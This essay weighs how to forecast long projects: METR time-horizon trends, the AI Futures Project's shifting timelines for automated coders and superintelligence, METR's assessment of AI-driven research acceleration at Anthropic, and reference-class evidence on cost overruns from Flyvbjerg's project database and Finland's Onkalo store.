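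The problems with human times seem to affect the level of the trend more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and that could change the slope as well.

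The tasks are a bigger problem. METR acknowledges that all of them can be scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In November METR tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

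Companies' records of everyday use support the same conclusion. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's tests predict tasks 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were less expert in each task than a company's own staff, who may work up to ten times as fast.

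A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the tests by only about 20 months if the horizons for both doubled every four months. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than that from June to October 2026. Improvement looks faster on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. These records are too short to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over.

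### The missing threshold

Even with a perfect trend in time horizons, forecasters can't derive a date for AGI or superintelligence until they decide how long a horizon is enough. For solar power, the threshold was the price of competing electricity, and for fusion it is the Lawson criterion. For AI, Kokotajlo asked in the AI Futures Project's 2025 model description whether a horizon of one month at 80 per cent success would be enough to automate coding, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

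The table extends the trend from 12 hours in February 2026 to three possible thresholds, using METR's easier standard of 50 per cent success.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| 100 working years | July 2029 | October 2030 | August 2033 |

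Because the growth is exponential, a 1,200-fold disagreement about the threshold changes the date by only two and a half to five and a half years. But all nine dates assume that the trend continues. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, the fast trend since 2024 would last only another two or three years. Under Farmer and Lafond's error formula, errors also grow quickly once a forecast extends further ahead than its data reach back.

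It is also possible that no horizon on this scale is sufficient. An AI system that could complete any well-specified programming job, however long, would have an enormous horizon, but it might still choose poor research questions and need people to direct its work.

Company revenue is easier to measure but has the same problem. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, nearly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits there is "something silly" about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. It also does not know what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

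### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is meant to account for the use of AI to build better AI, which simple trends leave out. It simulates progress at a leading company in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

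The paper defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This is more precise than "greatly exceeds", but nobody has a common scale for measuring those gaps.

The original version dates the automated coder by extending METR's trend and adjusting it for growth in computing, staff and help from AI. To get from the automated coder to a SAR, the model adds "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. A company's computers limit how many experiments it can run, so faster coding alone isn't enough.

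The result of the last stage depends largely on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the last, ten doublings take 19 months. If each takes 20 per cent longer, ten doublings take 13 years. In the model's median case in December 2025, each doubling took longer than the last, counting only improvements in research taste, but in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings got faster. More computing power would speed up both cases.

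The model uses data on computing growth and METR's horizons. Its authors call the inputs without data behind them "intuitive guesses", including the horizon needed for an automated coder and how fast research ideas become harder to find. The model is therefore useful for working out what follows from a set of beliefs about AI research, but it can't show that those beliefs are correct.

### titotal's critique

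The team's earlier model, published with the "AI 2027" scenario in April 2025, gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder. That June a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of it. One main target was the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take about 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an unlimited number of doublings takes:

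4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after less than four years. Starting with a horizon of one second instead of one hour adds about 12 doublings, but the date still falls within 45 months. titotal pointed out that AI systems' current abilities therefore had very little effect on the answer, and argued that neither past data nor a good theory supported such a curve.

The AI Futures argument for an accelerating curve is that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, which cannot happen under steady exponential growth. This is a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some time, but it assumes that AI will get that far and does not show that the acceleration has begun. With Kokotajlo's settings for the December 2025 model, replacing the accelerating curve with a steady exponential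 moved the forecast for the automated coder five years later, to 2034.

titotal also found faults in how the old model handled AI's help with research. In December the AI Futures Project published its new model and moved the median for a superhuman coder three to five years later. About two years of the longer figure came from smaller speed-ups before full automation. The old model had wrongly assumed that progress would not get harder as researchers used up the easy ideas, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI. Slower growth in computing and staff added a year, the need for computing to run experiments another, and changes to other inputs the last. The team's forecast for superintelligence moved to about 2034.

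### From 2034 back to 2027

The next revisions went in the other direction. The table gives the median dates of the two forecasters with the longest records, except in the last row, which gives the authors' joint verdict.

| Forecast as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated coder |
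| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated coder |
| November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. New models had continued the fast trend, so the two forecasters shortened their estimated doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reduction alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

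By August the authors were no longer content with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added forecasts based on revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20:

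log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) × 5 = 21 months

This gives May 2028. The current uplift is hard to measure. An experiment by METR found a speed-up as low as 1.04, which METR thought was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of 4 in a survey, but they may have been too optimistic. With the other inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 using METR's figure and in autumn 2027 using the survey's.

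In the full model, the forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The authors found this somewhat encouraging, although they had chosen the uncertain inputs for all three.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November, METR's study of Anthropic led the team to infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by then. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the study's most important evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

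They reached these dates partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which put the median for a SAR at February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028.

If at least some simulations describe the world correctly, keeping only those that match what happened is a sound way to learn. A forecaster who runs 10,000 simulations and finds that fewer than 400 match can use those to forecast the next step. But the mismatch may also mean that the model has the wrong structure, and that the remaining simulations are also wrong and matched by luck. The authors looked for the cause of their error but could not reach a firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

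### Learning or weak foundations?

AI Futures deserves credit for publishing probabilities that could embarrass it. Readers could tell how surprising November's estimate was only because of the August figure of 4 per cent. Its dates have also moved both earlier and later, which counts in its favour, because a forecaster whose revisions always go in the same direction should anticipate the next one and make it now.

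Adding up the squares of a forecaster's changes in probability is a simple check on whether she revises too much. If she is calibrated and gives an event probability p, the total of her later squared changes, including the final change to 0 or 1, should average p × (1 − p). For example, a hypothetical forecaster who gives a SAR by the end of 2027 a 25 per cent chance has an expected total of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If she falls to 10 per cent and then rises to 60, her total is already 0.15² + 0.5², or about 0.27, before the outcome is known. One such case proves little, because the expected total is an average, but forecasters who regularly exceed it are reacting to noise or correcting earlier mistakes.

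The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their size. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project said that improved modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, mostly because it had found errors in its own calculations. In April it responded largely to measured progress, but also to Kokotajlo's new guess about the horizon required. In November it responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the lower end, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

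Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already published a figure of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Still, it was reasonable to trust a company's figure more after outsiders had examined it.

The models helped their authors notice when events differed from their expectations, but the forecast dates were unstable. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070. A SAR is harder to build, so that forecast put one in 2027 near the early end of his range, but three months later he thought it likely. thezvi still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, and advises equally against any plan that needs a SAR to arrive after 2027 and any plan that fails if none has arrived by the end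 of that year.

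## Superintelligence: what measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

Unlike a fusion reactor, an AI system can help people build its successor. If it helps enough, each generation will arrive sooner than the one before. A weak form of this feedback loop has existed for decades, since engineers use computers to design computer chips. People who forecast superintelligence within a few years expect a much stronger loop, in which AI eventually does all the research.

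### Good's argument and the number r

I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

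Diminishing returns could prevent this, as with Chalmers's argument. The outcome depends on what forecasters call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort lets the same computers do four times as much.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so it gets through research twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. The next doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

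2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, the result is less than 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | About 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 years |
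| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 15 months |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for image recognition. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, for the moment when AI first takes over all AI research. Their range includes the lowest and highest values in the table, and it allows for both an explosion and almost no further progress.

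The estimates share a weakness, which is that AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the two in 2025 with data from four companies. In one version of their analysis, extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power. In another, they hardly could, and a fixed supply of computers would stop an intelligence explosion early.

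### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis is unusual enough to need strong evidence, and that its supporters have not supplied it. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

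The example helps him less than it seems to. Over about 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, or an r of about 5. Had chips been able to do the research on chips, progress would have accelerated even though each idea was harder to find than the last. (This is a rough figure, and it leaves out the rising cost of chip factories.)

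Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI does nine tenths of the research instantly and the rest continues at its old speed, research becomes only ten times faster. Supporters reply that they mean AI that can do every research task, so no part would be left for humans to do slowly. But experiments would still need time on computers, and a thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same machines would spend most of their time waiting for results.

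He also observes that in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in ability. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Neither scale measures how much better a system would become at AI research. He also objects that there are physical limits, which would certainly end an explosion at some point, but that could be long after machines had overtaken people.

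Thorstad is right that Good's argument by itself doesn't establish an intelligence explosion. But his objections don't show that r is below 1, and answering the question requires measuring how AI affects research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. In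 a few cases, the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The team did not fully agree, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on the study.

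### The index behind the figure

The main public evidence comes from a capability index, which combines many tests into a single score, so that it can still measure progress after models get nearly full marks on the easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's index is based, gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and fits them to a curve:

test score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

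The parameter a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50 per cent, one with 150 scores 73 per cent and one with 180 scores 98 per cent. If some models have taken both this test and a harder one, their scores can be used to place both tests on the same scale. METR fits a similar curve for time horizons, but it bases difficulty on how long people take to do the tasks, whereas this method estimates difficulty from the models' scores.

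Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also repeated the calculation with other reasonable choices of method and data, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that almost every version gave a result of around two.

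When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models, in which case 1.9 may be accurate for Anthropic.

The figure also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, did not include the newest models and was 1.7. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed Mythos, and then returned to the old rate, but the unreleased models rule this out.

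Toby Ord thinks the jump still matters. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After adjusting for that gain, he gets a factor of about 1.4, using a different method from the one behind METR's 1.4 for all developers. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index is just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and that other evidence mattered more. Ord's correction is reasonable for the index, but outsiders can't tell how much it would change the other evidence.

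The distance between two models' scores on the index also depends on the assumed curve, and a differently shaped curve could make the recent line less steep. The trend depends on the choice of tests too. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found an earlier acceleration on other measures of capability but none on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies' recent training hasn't focused on such conditions.

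### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and 80 per cent of the increase comes from AI, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used for its November forecasts.

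The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, because Anthropic's Claude models became able to write code on their own for hours at about that time. One researcher told METR that his colleagues had found promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

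People still direct most AI research at Anthropic. The company says that, according to ratings made by its own models, Claude led about a quarter of this research under human supervision in August, up from almost none earlier in the year. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff also estimated that the latest model made them 12 times as fast, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

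People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a METR experiment from early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge the effect. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

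Counts of finished work avoid this problem but have others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies each researcher's total output had more than doubled. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which may be wrong if AI writes longer programs for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

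Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, r could still be below 1. A better tool can speed up a laboratory once without making it any faster after that. An explosion requires each new generation of AI to raise the pace again, and one year of faster progress is too short to show whether that is happening. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the result.

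### Tadepalli's objections

The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the data convinced him it was right. By 22 November he had changed his mind about what it implied. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing for experiments may explain much of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing, but researchers also use computers to try out ideas before a large training run. A model by Ryan Greenblatt suggests that if experimental computing grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks experimental computing must have grown unusually fast, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computers.

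That last argument can also be used against him. If Anthropic expanded its experimental computing because AI let its staff design and run more experiments, then AI also caused part of the gain from the extra computers, and it may be impossible to divide the credit. His objection matters more for the future, because a company can't double its computing quickly, and an explosion that depends on more computers can go no faster than they can be supplied.

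Tadepalli also thinks the self-reported speed-ups imply absurd choices. Greenblatt had defined such a speed-up strictly in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold speed-up means that AI is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought even that was very unlikely. Tadepalli, who had earlier used a sevenfold speed-up to explain METR's result, now calculates that at that level Anthropic would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best AI.

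The 98 per cent figure fits a rule in which doubling everyone's speed helps as much as quadrupling the staff, because people who work side by side duplicate effort and wait for one another. Under that rule, a sevenfold increase in speed is equivalent to having 49 times the staff, and a company left with one forty-ninth of its researchers has lost 98 per cent of them. Tadepalli suspects that the way people answer is partly to blame. For example, someone who says she is 12 times as productive might hesitate to say she is 1,100 per cent more productive.

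OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing, or 40 per cent of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. Multiplying this overall speedup by the factor of 1.24 from experimental computing gives about 1.4. This would match the lower estimates for Anthropic but be well below 1.9.

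But the OpenAI question was about the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already available in December 2025. The 1.3 therefore excludes any help that AI gave before then, whereas METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period that ended in October 2025. The answers also come from a different company with different models. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger than the survey implies.

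His third piece of evidence concerns Google DeepMind. He had thought OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better internal models to help with research, but Google's newest Gemini models have nearly caught up on public tests. DeepMind's published results on research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If help from AI were the main source of progress, the company with less of it should have fallen further behind. He concedes that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models.

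Tadepalli's most important objection applies even if METR is right. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but a superintelligence must also surpass people in fields where data is scarce and good work is hard to recognise. The study gives people who expected AI to stall before reaching those fields no reason to change their minds. The usual reply is that superhuman AI researchers could find ways for machines to learn from much less data. This is plausible, but no measurements support it yet. In METR's own tests that month, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which supports Tadepalli's objection.

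There is some evidence that the index also misses progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that improvement in mathematics test scores hasn't sped up much, even while AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Philosopher Dan Williams, who shares many of the doubts about an explosion, grants in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that none of the sceptics' arguments he knows is decisive. He thinks the best of them are about how fast and how far AI will go, not its general direction.

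### What outsiders can check

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but he acknowledges that the redactions also protect a commercial advantage.

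An earlier episode shows why outside access matters. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. In a document released publicly in August, it said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

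In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's evidence in the February edition of the risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model users was too small and too coarse to show much. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the claim is somewhat more credible than one in a blog post. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

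Outsiders can check more slowly by testing the models that companies release. If Anthropic keeps up its recent pace, its models should gain nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate between October 2026 and October 2027, and more if the feedback is getting stronger. At Ord's rate, they would gain about 1.4 years' worth. But Anthropic may keep its best models private for longer, and it announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. If released models improve more slowly in 2027, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the feedback has weakened or the company has delayed training or withheld models.

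## Which long projects can be planned with confidence

Builders can plan a long project most confidently when they are repeating steps that have worked before and can tell quickly when a step has failed. The famous programmes and the records of thousands of ordinary projects both support this, although the famous programmes are too few to prove it.

### Eight projects compared

The first three rows of the table describe the time when governments committed serious money, and the others describe the end of 2026.

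| Project | Does theory permit it? | Existence proof? | Measurable threshold? | Known route? | Trend or reference class? | How have its dates fared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941–42 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for uranium | No | The 1944 timetable held to within weeks |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Yes | In part | Yes | In outline | Weak | Met the deadline |
| Human genome, 1990 | Yes | In part | Yes, but "finished" left out 8 per cent | Yes | Yes, cost per letter | Met the deadline |
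| Fusion electricity | Yes, but not at what price | No | Yes | In outline | A fast trend that stopped in 1995 | Every date that has passed was too early |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | Yes, if errors are rare and not strongly correlated | No | Yes | On paper | The estimated requirement is falling fast | Mostly not yet due |
| Molecular manufacturing | Probably | In part | Only if forecasters specify one | No | No close one | Too early |
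| Starshot probe | Yes for the propulsion | In part | Yes | In outline | Laser prices | 2036 looks very unlikely |
| Superintelligence | Probably | Up to human level | Not an agreed one | Several candidates, none complete | Test scores, but no score is known to be enough | Early dates failed; recent forecasts of test results were too late |

All eight projects are possible in theory, or probably are, so theoretical possibility can't explain why some met their forecast dates. Existence proofs don't explain it either, since the bomb project started without one. Nor does having a precise threshold for success, since fusion has an unusually precise one in the Lawson criterion and its forecast dates have been among the least accurate.

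Whether anyone knew a route to the goal is a better guide. The bomb and genome projects had one, and molecular manufacturing has none. But in 1961 NASA knew its route to the Moon only in outline, and the routes to fusion electricity and Starshot are also known only in outline today. NASA had a fast-growing budget, and its engine tests quickly exposed bad designs. Fusion researchers had to build large tokamaks to find out how they lose heat, and the next one has taken decades. Even quick tests don't guarantee that a project will finish on time, however. The National Ignition Facility could fire its laser repeatedly and still reached its goal about a decade late.

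AI developers are better placed than fusion researchers in this respect, because they can test a new model within days of training it. They lose this advantage on tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

Of the eight projects, three met their dates, three missed them or almost certainly will, and two have no clear result. If an irrelevant question happened to get three yeses and three noes for the first six, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the yeses were exactly the three successes. With six such questions, the chance that at least one would match is about one in four. Anyone filling in the table also knows how the projects turned out, and may be tempted to call the successful projects' routes "known" for that reason.

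### Thousands of ordinary projects

Ordinary projects provide a much larger sample. Bent Flyvbjerg told CleanTechnica (2024) that his first dataset, published in 2002, covered 258 projects and was the largest in the world at the time. His database now has more than 16,000. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5 per cent of them went over budget, over schedule or both. Thought Economics quotes him as saying that only 0.5 per cent met their budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits.

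*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 of these projects across 23 types. It measures each cost overrun from the final decision to build and excludes inflation. The table shows eight of the types.

| Type of project | Number | Mean overrun | Share more than 50 per cent over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
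| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

An average overrun can hide the risk of a much larger one. The IT projects had a mean overrun of 73 per cent, but more than four fifths of them stayed within 50 per cent of their budgets. If those projects averaged no overrun, the rest must have cost an average of five times their estimates.

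Flyvbjerg's explanation is modularity. A solar farm consists of identical cells joined into panels and rows, so the builders have practised almost every step many times before they finish. A nuclear waste store, by contrast, is designed for one particular body of rock. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues classify solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as "modular natives", meaning modular from the start. These projects had a mean overrun of 12 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for all other projects.

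The worst cases differ even more. In the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to the largest overruns, the share of projects costing more than x times their estimate is proportional to:

1/x^α

They found that α is 2.63 for modular projects and 0.97 for the rest, so doubling x cuts the share to about a sixth for modular projects but only to about half for the others. When α is 1 or less, the curve has no finite average, although real costs are finite because someone eventually cancels a project that keeps getting more expensive. However many past projects a planner collects, the next one may be bad enough to raise the average again, which is a serious problem for reference class forecasting.

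These results need caution because Flyvbjerg and colleagues, as they admit, had no independent measure of modularity, and the four project types they call modular are the four at the top of their own ranking. Pipelines make up 71 per cent of the modular projects and IT just over half of the others, so the comparison is largely between pipelines and IT. The headline figure of 91.5 per cent needs caution too. Only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects cost more than their estimates, so nearly half kept to their budgets. Both figures can be right only if most of the projects that kept to their budgets finished late, or if the figures come from different sets of projects.

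Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's earlier transport studies blamed too much on bias. Clients often change what they want after the first estimate, and a longer tunnel costs more even if the estimate for the shorter one was honest. This criticism concerns the causes of overruns, so a planner estimating the final bill still has to allow for clients who change their minds. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think their sample may make projects look better than they are, because organisations that keep good records probably also manage projects well.

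A separate dataset, which covers 662 energy projects in 83 countries according to Green Building Africa, shows the same broad pattern. Researchers at Boston University found that the projects cost 40 per cent more than expected on average and finished almost two years late, with nuclear power stations 102.5 per cent over budget. An older study, described in Grist's *wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, found that larger dams had larger overruns, but nuclear stations had overruns at any size. Making a reactor smaller may therefore not reduce overruns much unless builders also make many copies of it.

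The Human Genome Project was modular because its laboratories repeated one operation millions of times. ITER is close to the opposite, with chamber sectors that fit together poorly.

### Onkalo

Onkalo, Finland's store for used nuclear fuel, belongs to the type of project with the worst average overrun, yet it has followed its timetable fairly closely for more than forty years. In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for choosing a site by 2000 and burying the first fuel around 2020.

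Posiva, the company in charge, chose the site in 1999. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* reports that the local municipality approved the choice, and that parliament ratified the project in 2001 on condition that investigators check the rock at the depth where the fuel would go. They started tunnelling in 2004 and reached that depth in 2010. The government therefore had evidence from the rock itself before it licensed construction of the full store in 2015.

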